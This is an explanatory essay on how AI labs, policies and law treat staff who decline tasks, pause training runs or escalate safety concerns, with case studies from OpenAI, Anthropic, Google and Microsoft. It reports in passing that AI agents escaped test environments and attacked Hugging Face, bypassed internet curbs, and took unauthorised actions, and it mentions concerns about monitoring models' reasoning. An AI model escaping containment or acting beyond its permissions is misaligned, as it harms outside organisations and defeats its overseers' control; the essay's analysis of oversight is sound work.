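# What happens to AI lab staff who refuse tasks, pause work or raise concerns

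## Three permissions and what using one can cost

Some employers promise their staff one or more of three permissions: to refuse a task, to stop work that looks dangerous, and to take a concern past a manager who does not share it. Such promises have a long history in factories, hospitals and aviation. In 2026 they drew wide attention at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their test environments and attacked the software company Hugging Face and other organisations. The same year, Google agreed to let the US military use its AI models on classified networks. Staff at both companies objected, and some of those who did no longer work there.

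A written promise only partly determines what happens to the person who uses it. An engineer can keep her job because of the rule and still, a year later, have dull projects and a manager who no longer counts on her.

### What a worker may do

A *permission to refuse* is a rule or promise that lets a worker decline a particular task or project and keep the job. At an AI lab, the obvious use is to decline military work. If Google asked an engineer to adapt Gemini, its main AI model, for a classified Pentagon network, an engineer with this permission could say no and the manager would look for someone else.

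Sofia Liguori's case is close to this but doesn't quite fit. She was a research engineer at Google DeepMind who worked on routing power through electrical grids. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, an HR NEWS newsletter piece that draws on her interviews, recounts that the day after Google announced its classified contract in April 2026, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. In October she resigned, which a permission to refuse is supposed to make unnecessary. But her own project had nothing to do with weapons, so a right to decline tasks would not have addressed her objection, which was to the company's other work. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, other DeepMind researchers, including Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner, also left over the military agreements.

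*Stop-work authority* is the power of any worker, whatever their rank, to halt a task they think unsafe until someone has reviewed it. In an AI lab the task might be a training run, the long computation that produces or improves a model. A procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. As with stop-work authority, doubt is enough to require a halt. But the procedure applies to certain teams after an alarm, and doesn't give a researcher elsewhere in the company the power to halt a run they are worried about. In September, amid confusion over whether a run should stop, staff halted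 it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

An *escalation channel* is a recognised route for taking a concern above or around one's manager, inside or outside the organisation. Inside the organisation, the route usually ends at the board of directors. In October 2026, the week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what its models are doing, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Because they had already been dismissed, their letter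 is an example of where to take such a concern but gives little evidence of how a current employee would be treated for raising one.

One concern raised inside OpenAI did not get as far as the board. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. New York Times reporters saw the messages and reported the case in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026).

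### What the organisation gives up

When someone declines a task, the organisation has to find another person to do it. This is easy if many people can do the work, but much harder if the objector is one of three who understand the system. It also gets harder as more people decline, and if the whole team does, the project cannot go ahead.

A halt delays the work. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards after the Hugging Face attack had brought ["great cost and delays"](#) to its research.

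 Everyone who was waiting for the paused work bears part of that, and most of them had no say in it.

Escalation may take very little time, but it requires someone to reopen a decision, often the executive who made it. Granting the request means admitting that the original decision was at least incomplete. In practice, the request to reconsider is hard to separate from the demand for time. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives wanted a decision reconsidered, and the executives replied about the release date.

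The same moral objection can also lead staff to make different requests. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) describes an open letter that more than 560 Google employees signed in April 2026 and addressed to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to reject classified work altogether, not just to transfer them away from military projects, which a manager might have arranged. Google signed the agreement anyway. Even a generous permission to refuse tasks would not have given the signatories what they asked for.

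### Penalties on and off the record

*Retaliation* here means a formal or provable penalty for objecting, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. An *informal penalty* is one that leaves little record: duller assignments, exclusion from meetings, a less favorable reference or a lower rating.

Even a dismissal can be hard to classify. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, but the reason is disputed. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was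 losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders reject all of this. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they say that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter describes, and that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

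An outsider cannot settle this from these statements, partly because raising a concern always involves some conduct, such as sending a document, talking to an auditor or copying in a director. An employer can punish the conduct and sincerely deny punishing the concern, or it can use the conduct as a pretext for punishing the concern. The two cases look much the same from outside, especially if nobody writes the reasons down.

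Informal consequences are even harder to protect against. Imagine a researcher who halts a training run in March, then gets a less interesting project in May and a middling rating in December. Her manager can give an ordinary reason for each decision, and may well believe it. She would have very little evidence to support a complaint under a policy against retaliation.

A *feared cost* is what staff expect to happen if they object, and it should also be kept separate from an *experienced cost*, which is what does happen to those who object. Liguori told the BBC that people at DeepMind are "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports her remark along with Google's reply that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Both statements could be true, because she was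 describing what people expect and Google was describing its rules. Neither statement covers what happened to people who used those channels.

Fear does harm whether or not it is justified. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute and no longer work at OpenAI, so their statement is not a measure of how afraid staff are. But it is plausible even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely correct, because staff who do not know exactly what conduct was unacceptable will avoid anything close to it. Staff can also be harmed without fearing or noticing it, as when a researcher never hears about a project she would otherwise have led.

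### Why a manager may read refusal as low commitment

Commitment is hard to observe directly, so managers infer it from behaviour, including whether someone uses a permission. Using one can therefore lower a person's *perceived commitment*, meaning how devoted to the work, the team or the mission others judge them to be, even when their manager bears them no ill will.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a manager with 1,000 staff believes that 80% of them are committed. In a given year, 10% of the committed staff and 30% of the uncommitted staff use a permission to refuse. That makes 80 committed users and 60 uncommitted ones, so about 57% of users are committed. If the manager learns that a particular person has used the permission, and knows nothing else about them, her estimate of the chance that they are committed should fall from 80% to about 57%. It should fall this far even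 if the person is in fact highly committed.

If use becomes common, with 50% of committed and 60% of uncommitted staff using the permission, there are 400 committed users and 120 uncommitted ones. The manager's belief that a user is committed then falls only to about 77%.

What drives the result is the ratio between the two rates of use. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the manager starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a person is committed and multiplies them by the committed rate divided by the uncommitted rate:

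- rare use: 4 × (10/30) ≈ 1.33, or about 57%
- common use: 4 × (50/60) ≈ 3.33, or about 77%

Using a permission carries less stigma when many committed staff use it, because this limits how lopsided that ratio can become. Once half of them do, the manager's belief that someone who uses it is committed cannot fall below about 67%, even if every uncommitted colleague uses it too. If instead only 1% of committed staff use it, against 30% of the uncommitted, the belief drops to about 12%. An employer who wants people to use a permission therefore has a reason to make using it ordinary, perhaps by asking everyone each quarter whether there is a project they would rather not do.

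Fear has the opposite effect. If committed staff have the most to lose inside the company and stop using the permission first, the people who still use it look worse on average, so the next person has more to fear from using it.

All this assumes that uncommitted people use the option more. That seems reasonable for declining a task, since declining also gets a person out of work. But uncommitted people may be less likely to raise safety concerns. Someone indifferent to a lab's mission has little reason to spend an evening writing to its board, and the three dismissed researchers described OpenAI's mission as central to their lives. If the original rates were swapped, so that 30% of committed and 10% of uncommitted staff raised concerns, seeing someone raise one should increase the manager's belief that the person is committed from 80% to about 92%. Her judgment may also depend on what she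 thinks people should be committed to, since one email about inadequate monitoring could raise her estimate of the sender's commitment to safety and lower her estimate of their commitment to the release date. Experiments on how managers and colleagues judge objectors can test whether they see objecting as a sign of more or less commitment.

### One person pays and many people benefit

Suppose an engineer sees a one-in-ten chance that halting a run will set her career back by an amount she values at $100,000, so her expected cost is $10,000. The halt would prevent an expected $10 million of damage, spread evenly over a million people including her. (These figures are invented as well.) The total benefit is a thousand times her expected cost, but her own share of it is only $10. If she considered only her own interests, she would let the run continue. People object anyway because they care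 about others or about their own integrity, but a system that relies on this leaves a few employees to bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

Having more witnesses does not necessarily make it more likely that someone will speak up. In what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, each person would speak up if nobody else would, but would rather somebody else did it. Suppose each witness would gain twice as much from the fix as they would lose by objecting. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, two witnesses both stay silent 25% of the time, while ten all stay silent about 46% of the time.

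Staff who act together share the risk. When hundreds sign a letter, each signature reveals less about the person who signed, and a company would find it awkward to punish them all. Still, about a third of the Google signatories stayed anonymous, according to The Irish Times, and some of them presumably doubted that numbers alone would protect them. A petition is also no use to someone who sees a training run going wrong at night and has to decide alone what to do.

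Labs face a similar mismatch. A company that delays a release bears the burden of the delay, while some of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face. An executive responsible for the release date will feel that burden much more sharply than the benefit to outsiders.

### What the evidence leaves out

Dismissals are more likely to become public than objections that are quietly accepted. If an engineer declines a project and her manager gives it to someone else, the press doesn't hear about it. The two OpenAI employees' emails came to light only after the company's models had attacked other organisations. If the executives had agreed and added the monitoring, the emails would probably have stayed private. A list of known cases therefore probably exaggerates how often objecting ends in dismissal. It may also understate the informal penalties, which also rarely become public.

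People who object also differ from people who do not. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a rival lab; Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI safety body; and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI systems. People with records like these can probably find work again more easily than a junior engineer on a visa. If objectors do well afterwards, the reason may only be that people with good prospects were more willing to object. The bias can also run the other way, because someone already on bad terms with a manager may be more willing to object and may have been due a poor rating the next year anyway. A fair comparison needs similar people, only some of whom objected, which is hard to arrange outside an experiment.

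Researchers also survey staff about their fears more often than they track what happens to people who object. An anonymous questionnaire takes a few minutes to fill in, while tracking objectors' pay, assignments and promotions takes years and requires personnel records that the employer has little reason to hand over. If half of a lab's staff said in a survey that objecting would hurt their careers, that would be a good reason to expect people there to keep quiet, but it wouldn't show whether they were right.

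## What AI labs' rules and the law let staff do

AI labs have written far more about how staff may raise concerns than about when they may stop or decline work. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on raising concerns, and Google has a public code of conduct. Employment law adds some protection, mostly for people who report rule-breaking.

### Raising a concern at OpenAI

The original version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) treated an AI safety concern as a report that someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy on the safe development of AI. Employees and outside contractors could report these to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which accepted anonymous reports. If an engineer thought a planned launch was dangerous but nobody had broken a rule, her objection counted as a concern about a business or policy decision. OpenAI referred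 those concerns to the teams responsible for the subject, so her objection might go back to the people who had planned the launch.

OpenAI changed this in January 2026. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule or turn out to be right, as long as the employee reasonably believes the matter needs more attention. The policy's examples include insufficient mitigations and weaknesses in monitoring, so the definition covers the kind of worry that two employees emailed to OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack.

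OpenAI says ordinary work discussions are often the best place for such concerns. Staff who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Compliance's review is fairly limited, though. It tries to establish whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If it concludes that they are making a business decision with the appropriate colleagues involved, the original decision can stand. This is still better than the 2024 arrangement, because someone outside the team checks that the decision makers have heard the objection.

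OpenAI's policy gives timeframes for handling reports of misconduct but not for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some types of complaint, it may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Work doesn't have to stop during the review, so a researcher worried about a training run that finishes in three weeks could still be waiting for an answer when it ends.

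OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, reducing someone's responsibilities, and subtler treatment such as a pattern of intentionally isolating them. It therefore covers some of the informal penalties that are hardest to prove. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", although OpenAI had said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, that its ban on retaliation covers negative performance reviews.

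The two statements are compatible if a review written as punishment counts as retaliation and an honest one doesn't. Whether a review is retaliation then depends on the manager's motive. This definition works badly when a manager honestly thinks less of someone's commitment because they objected, and gives them a low rating. The employee is worse off for having objected, but the manager can truthfully say she was only managing performance.

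### Going outside the company

OpenAI's staff may report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California Attorney General among these authorities. When it published the new policy, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a *protected disclosure*. This is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which an employer cannot legally punish the worker.

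Safety nonprofits and journalists are not on the list. The policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Both rules are relevant to the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. An employee may well be safer sending her concerns to a senator than discussing them with an outside AI researcher who would understand them better. In the EU, the law may also protect her if she goes public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time.

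Reporting inside the company first has its own risks. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites figures from the SEC, the US securities regulator. About 75% of the people behind successful SEC cases had first raised the matter internally, compared with 95% in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Taken at face value, the odds that someone had reported internally were about six times higher in the retaliation cases (19 to 1, compared with 3 to 1). This estimate is very rough, because the two groups are not really comparable and securities fraud differs from AI safety. Still, it makes sense that internal reporting would increase the risk of retaliation, since an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

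### Anthropic and Google

In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to the company's president. AIWI called the document partial because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

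Because the policy is tied to the company's own commitments, weakening a commitment leaves staff with less basis for a report, even if they are just as worried. Anthropic had once committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Before then, an employee who saw training continue in those circumstances could have reported a broken commitment.

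Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the scaling policy, an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum is probably the natural place to raise a concern that doesn't involve a broken rule, although it isn't clear what anyone has to do with suggestions made there.

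Google had no public whistleblowing policy for DeepMind staff in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's code of conduct sets out channels for raising concerns and includes a "no retaliation" clause, both of which apply to employees and the extended workforce. The details are in internal policies, which Google engineers can presumably read. The company described these policies to the Institute but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot check the description.

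### How the policies scored

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, drawing on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The scores run from 0 to 10. The Institute grouped the criteria into five areas, and each overall score is the plain average of the five area scores. The results for the five highest-scoring companies were:

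| Area | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **4.9** | **4.8** | **4.7** | **2.2** | **1.0** |

The order of the top three means very little. Anthropic got 0 for making its policy accessible because it hadn't published one yet. Full marks on that criterion would raise its overall score to 5.0 and put it first. OpenAI got 0 on two criteria, deadlines for acknowledging reports and deadlines for giving feedback, and has since adopted both deadlines for misconduct. Full marks on both criteria would raise its score to 5.6, but that seems generous because safety concerns have no deadlines.

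The reliance on survey answers is a bigger problem. OpenAI told the Institute that its policy covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a breach of any specific policy. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text then in force, though OpenAI described its list of concerns as non-exhaustive. Other assessors have also reached very different results. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three.

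None of the eight companies scored above 0 for monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation, for offering a formal right of appeal, or for measuring outcomes such as retaliation and the satisfaction of people who raise concerns. OpenAI's new check takes place 30 to 45 days after a case closes, well short of 12 months. If a case closes in April, the check comes by mid-June and would miss a poor performance rating in December.

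### METR's desks at Anthropic

Since October 2026, Anthropic's staff have had another place to take a concern. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content.

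The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has said employees should share information with METR, apart from certain categories. METR's role is to assess risk, and the arrangement wasn't designed to handle complaints. But an engineer whose manager has dismissed a concern about monitoring can raise it, with the company's approval, with an outsider in the same office, and METR might include the problem in a published assessment. None of the internal channels at OpenAI or Anthropic lets staff take a concern to an outsider who might publish it.

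One of the excluded categories is model architecture, the internal design of a model, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. But the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say they had been worried about new architectures that could make a model's reasoning harder to follow. An Anthropic employee with that worry would have to be careful about how much she told METR.

She might also be careful about who sees her doing it. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private staff interviews. Privacy would help a great deal, because METR can do nothing about an employee's next performance rating, even though it can publish a criticism. Critics quoted by Reuters question how independent any evaluator can be when the labs choose their reviewers.

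OpenAI has tried something similar in a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to The Wall Street Journal.

### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, and both present the pauses as company decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its new flagship model. It put a longer hold on some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

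Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions. It also halted higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed when Anthropic described the changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review.

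It is unclear which executive or committee ordered either pause. At OpenAI the decision probably came from near the top, since a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new controls to add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of training. This also suggests a senior decision, because few managers, and even fewer researchers, could commit a company to that much extra computing.

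OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not include a power for individual staff to halt a run, and neither do the channels that Anthropic lists. These companies or other labs may have such a rule in an unpublished document. OpenAI staff stopped a run by hand in September, but they were responding to an alert under an existing procedure. Someone who stopped a run on her own judgment would be in a much weaker position. OpenAI promises not to punish staff for *raising* a concern, but an unauthorised halt is a different act, which the company might well treat as misuse of its systems.

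US workplace safety rules would rarely help an AI researcher who refuses a task. They protect a worker who refuses because she reasonably believes the task could kill or seriously injure her and there is no time to get an inspector. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), a case about maintenance workers who refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor. A training run that might attack another company's servers puts other people at risk, not the researcher running it.

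Some rules pause work without anyone having to object. In August, OpenAI kept many computing jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity paused until they met its strictest security standard, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A rule like this avoids the volunteer's dilemma because work stops by default and nobody has to take personal responsibility for the delay. But it only covers dangers that someone foresaw when writing it, so stop-work authority is most useful for dangers that nobody foresaw.

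### Who can decline a task

OpenAI forbids retaliation against staff for refusing to take part in misconduct, which means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. This rule would protect an employee who refused a manager's order to delete files under a legal hold, but not one who refused to work on a lawful military contract because she objected to it. Similarly, California's Labor Code (section 1102.5) bars employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in an activity only if the activity would break the law.

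Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's published channels give staff general permission to refuse lawful work on moral grounds, and the union at Google DeepMind has had to demand it. Staff at any lab can still ask their manager for other work, and many managers would probably agree. But staff would be relying on their manager's goodwill, and might be reluctant to ask more than once.

Religion is the main exception in US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires an employer to accommodate a worker's sincere religious belief or practice unless doing so would cause the business undue hardship. The Supreme Court strengthened this protection in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which held that the employer must show a burden that is substantial in the overall context of its business, not just a trivial cost. In 2026 Erin Maus and David Durman obtained exemptions from using AI on religious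 grounds.

A Quaker engineer might object if her lab asked her to adapt a model for choosing military targets. If many colleagues could do the work, the lab would struggle to show that excusing her was a substantial burden, and would probably have to reassign her. If hardly anyone else could do it, the lab would have a much better case. An exemption from using AI at all would be harder to get at an AI lab than at most employers, because it might leave very little of the job.

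The belief can come from outside organised religion, because US regulators also count moral beliefs that a person holds as strongly as traditional religious views. Political opinions and personal preferences don't count, and neither does a technical judgment that a model needs better monitoring. If two engineers declined the same project, one as a pacifist and the other because she thought the system would misidentify people, only the pacifist would have a claim under this rule.

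### Laws that protect reports

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, and dismissed staff may lose valuable future payouts. Whistleblower laws add to the prohibited reasons. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

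SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which many engineers at a lab are not. A protected report must give reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that a model might break into another company's servers would not obviously qualify, unless it also revealed a breach of the Act. For qualifying reports, large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. These updates partly make up for the lack of deadlines in OpenAI's policy.

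EU law protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive bans retaliation such as negative performance assessments, transfers of duties and withheld promotions. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another, justified reason. These protections don't apply to a researcher who thinks a training run is reckless but lawful, because they have no breach to report.

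The Directive also doesn't help most staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Transformer suggests that many of the Directive's protections still apply in the UK, but the UK left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. British workers rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43J voids any part of an employment contract, leaving settlement or other agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer, would therefore be void to the extent that it blocked such a disclosure. Section 43J covers only agreements, but section 47B forbids an employer to subject a worker to "any detriment" for a protected disclosure, and a worker could try to use it against a poor rating.

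US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore cover reports of some dangers even where no law has been broken. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the definition of risk in any federal law would be crucial, because a framework built around public health might not clearly cover emerging dangers such as AI persuasion.

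### Why a low rating is hard to challenge

Courts can treat a worse assignment as retaliation. Sheila White drove a forklift in a US railway yard. After she complained of sex discrimination, her employer moved her to dirtier, more strenuous track work at the same pay. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict in her favour and held that retaliation under Title VII includes anything that might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining.

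A researcher at a lab would find such a case harder to win, because White's new duties were plainly worse, while colleagues might disagree about whether a new research project is worse than the old one. The researcher would also have to show that her original concern was the kind the law protects and that her manager knew about it.

The employee must then prove that raising a concern caused her bad rating, which is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a lab's staff get a bad rating in a normal year, but 30% of those who have raised a concern do. Out of 100 people who raised one, 30 get a bad rating, and 20 of them would have got it anyway. With no other evidence, the chance that raising the concern made the difference for any one of the 30 is one in three. US civil courts generally require a claimant to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, so all 30 would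 fall short, including the ten who got a bad rating because they raised a concern. On statistics alone, none of them could win unless raising a concern more than doubled the rate of bad ratings.

SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. The employee needs to show only that her report contributed to what happened to her. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The EU's presumption of retaliation favors the employee even more. Neither rule helps much if an employee never learns that a manager passed her over for a project.

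A lab can see a pattern much more easily than an individual employee can, because it holds the ratings and assignments of everyone who raised a concern under their own name. AIWI wants companies to publish figures such as the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who leave after reporting. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and to internal and external reviews. For a year or two after people raise a concern, those reviews could compare their ratings and projects with those of similar colleagues. This could reveal a ten-point difference that no individual employee could prove.

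## Refusing military work at Google, 2018 to 2026

Google's staff have twice tried to stop the company from supplying AI to the Pentagon, succeeding in 2018 and failing in 2026. Between those attempts, Google dismissed more than two dozen people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Google's response seems to have depended more on how staff objected than on the cause. It has tolerated petitions and, in 2018, engineers who declined a task, but it dismissed people over the occupation of its offices.

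### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, Fortune (2018) reported. Google's part was software that recognised objects in drone footage. Employees learned of the contract in early 2018, and roughly 4,000 signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By mid-May about a dozen people had resigned, Gizmodo reported. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whom Google had asked to work on the project, also left that year.

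In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a meeting that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is good evidence that the protest changed the decision. The change also cost Google fairly little, since Greene had put the contract's value at only $9 million. Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violates international norms.

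There are no reports that Google punished anyone for signing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so nearly one in twenty had signed.

The best example of people declining a task comes from the same months. Nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported the refusal in June 2018. One of its sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature after hearing the engineers out. Another said that the engineers had managed to reduce its scope.

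Colleagues who shared their views treated the nine as heroes. How their managers saw them is unknown, and nobody seems to have tracked their later ratings or assignments. They had no formal permission to refuse, but they had skills that Google would have struggled to replace quickly. A junior engineer who refused alone might have fared much worse.

Meredith Whittaker may have been penalised less visibly. She led a research group at Google, was a prominent internal critic of Maven, and helped to organise a mass walkout in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following April she told colleagues that Google was going to change her role dramatically, and that she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics to stay. Google denied retaliating and said that it often reorganises teams. She left that summer. Even if Google did retaliate, the walkout was probably a bigger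 reason than Maven, so her case is weak evidence of what happens to staff who refuse military work.

Google also made the next protest harder to organise. In Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Laura Nolan says that after Maven the company cracked down on internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. Closing a mailing list makes it harder for objectors to find others who agree with them, which leaves each of them more exposed, even though it doesn't penalise anyone in particular.

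### Microsoft's offer to move people

Some Microsoft employees made a similar protest in October 2018, publishing an open letter against the company's bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google had just decided not to pursue the same contract. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied in a blog post that the company would keep selling to the military. He said employees who wanted to work on something else, for whatever reason, could look for another position in the company with help from human resources.

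This offer is weaker than permission to refuse. The objector still needs a vacancy and a manager who wants to hire her, and she may have to give up a project she has spent years on. But Smith presented it as something Microsoft already did for anybody who wanted a change. The advantage for objectors is that people also ask to transfer because they are bored or want to live in another city, so asking reveals little about an employee's commitment.

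It is unknown how often staff used the offer on ethical grounds. Microsoft does not appear to have published any figures, or any comparison of movers' later pay and promotions with those of colleagues who stayed. Perhaps hardly anyone used the offer, or perhaps many did and it worked well, but their moves looked like ordinary transfers.

Some staff thought the offer didn't address their objection. In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees protested against a contract worth about $480 million to supply the US Army with HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. They replied to Smith that engineers often don't know what the company will do with their work. Some had built HoloLens with architects and surgeons in mind, before the army contract existed. If they transferred, they could avoid further work on it, but the army could still use what they had already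 done.

### The Nimbus dismissals

Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google workers held sit-ins against the contract at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more in the following days. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid puts the total at about 50. According to HR NEWS, Google had not confirmed that number when the press first reported it.

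A Google spokesperson justified the dismissals by saying that employees had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel threatened, and that everyone dismissed was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings". Some of the dismissed workers dispute this, saying that many of those who lost their jobs had not entered the offices. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases, that Google had retaliated against them for protected activity. No outcome has become public.

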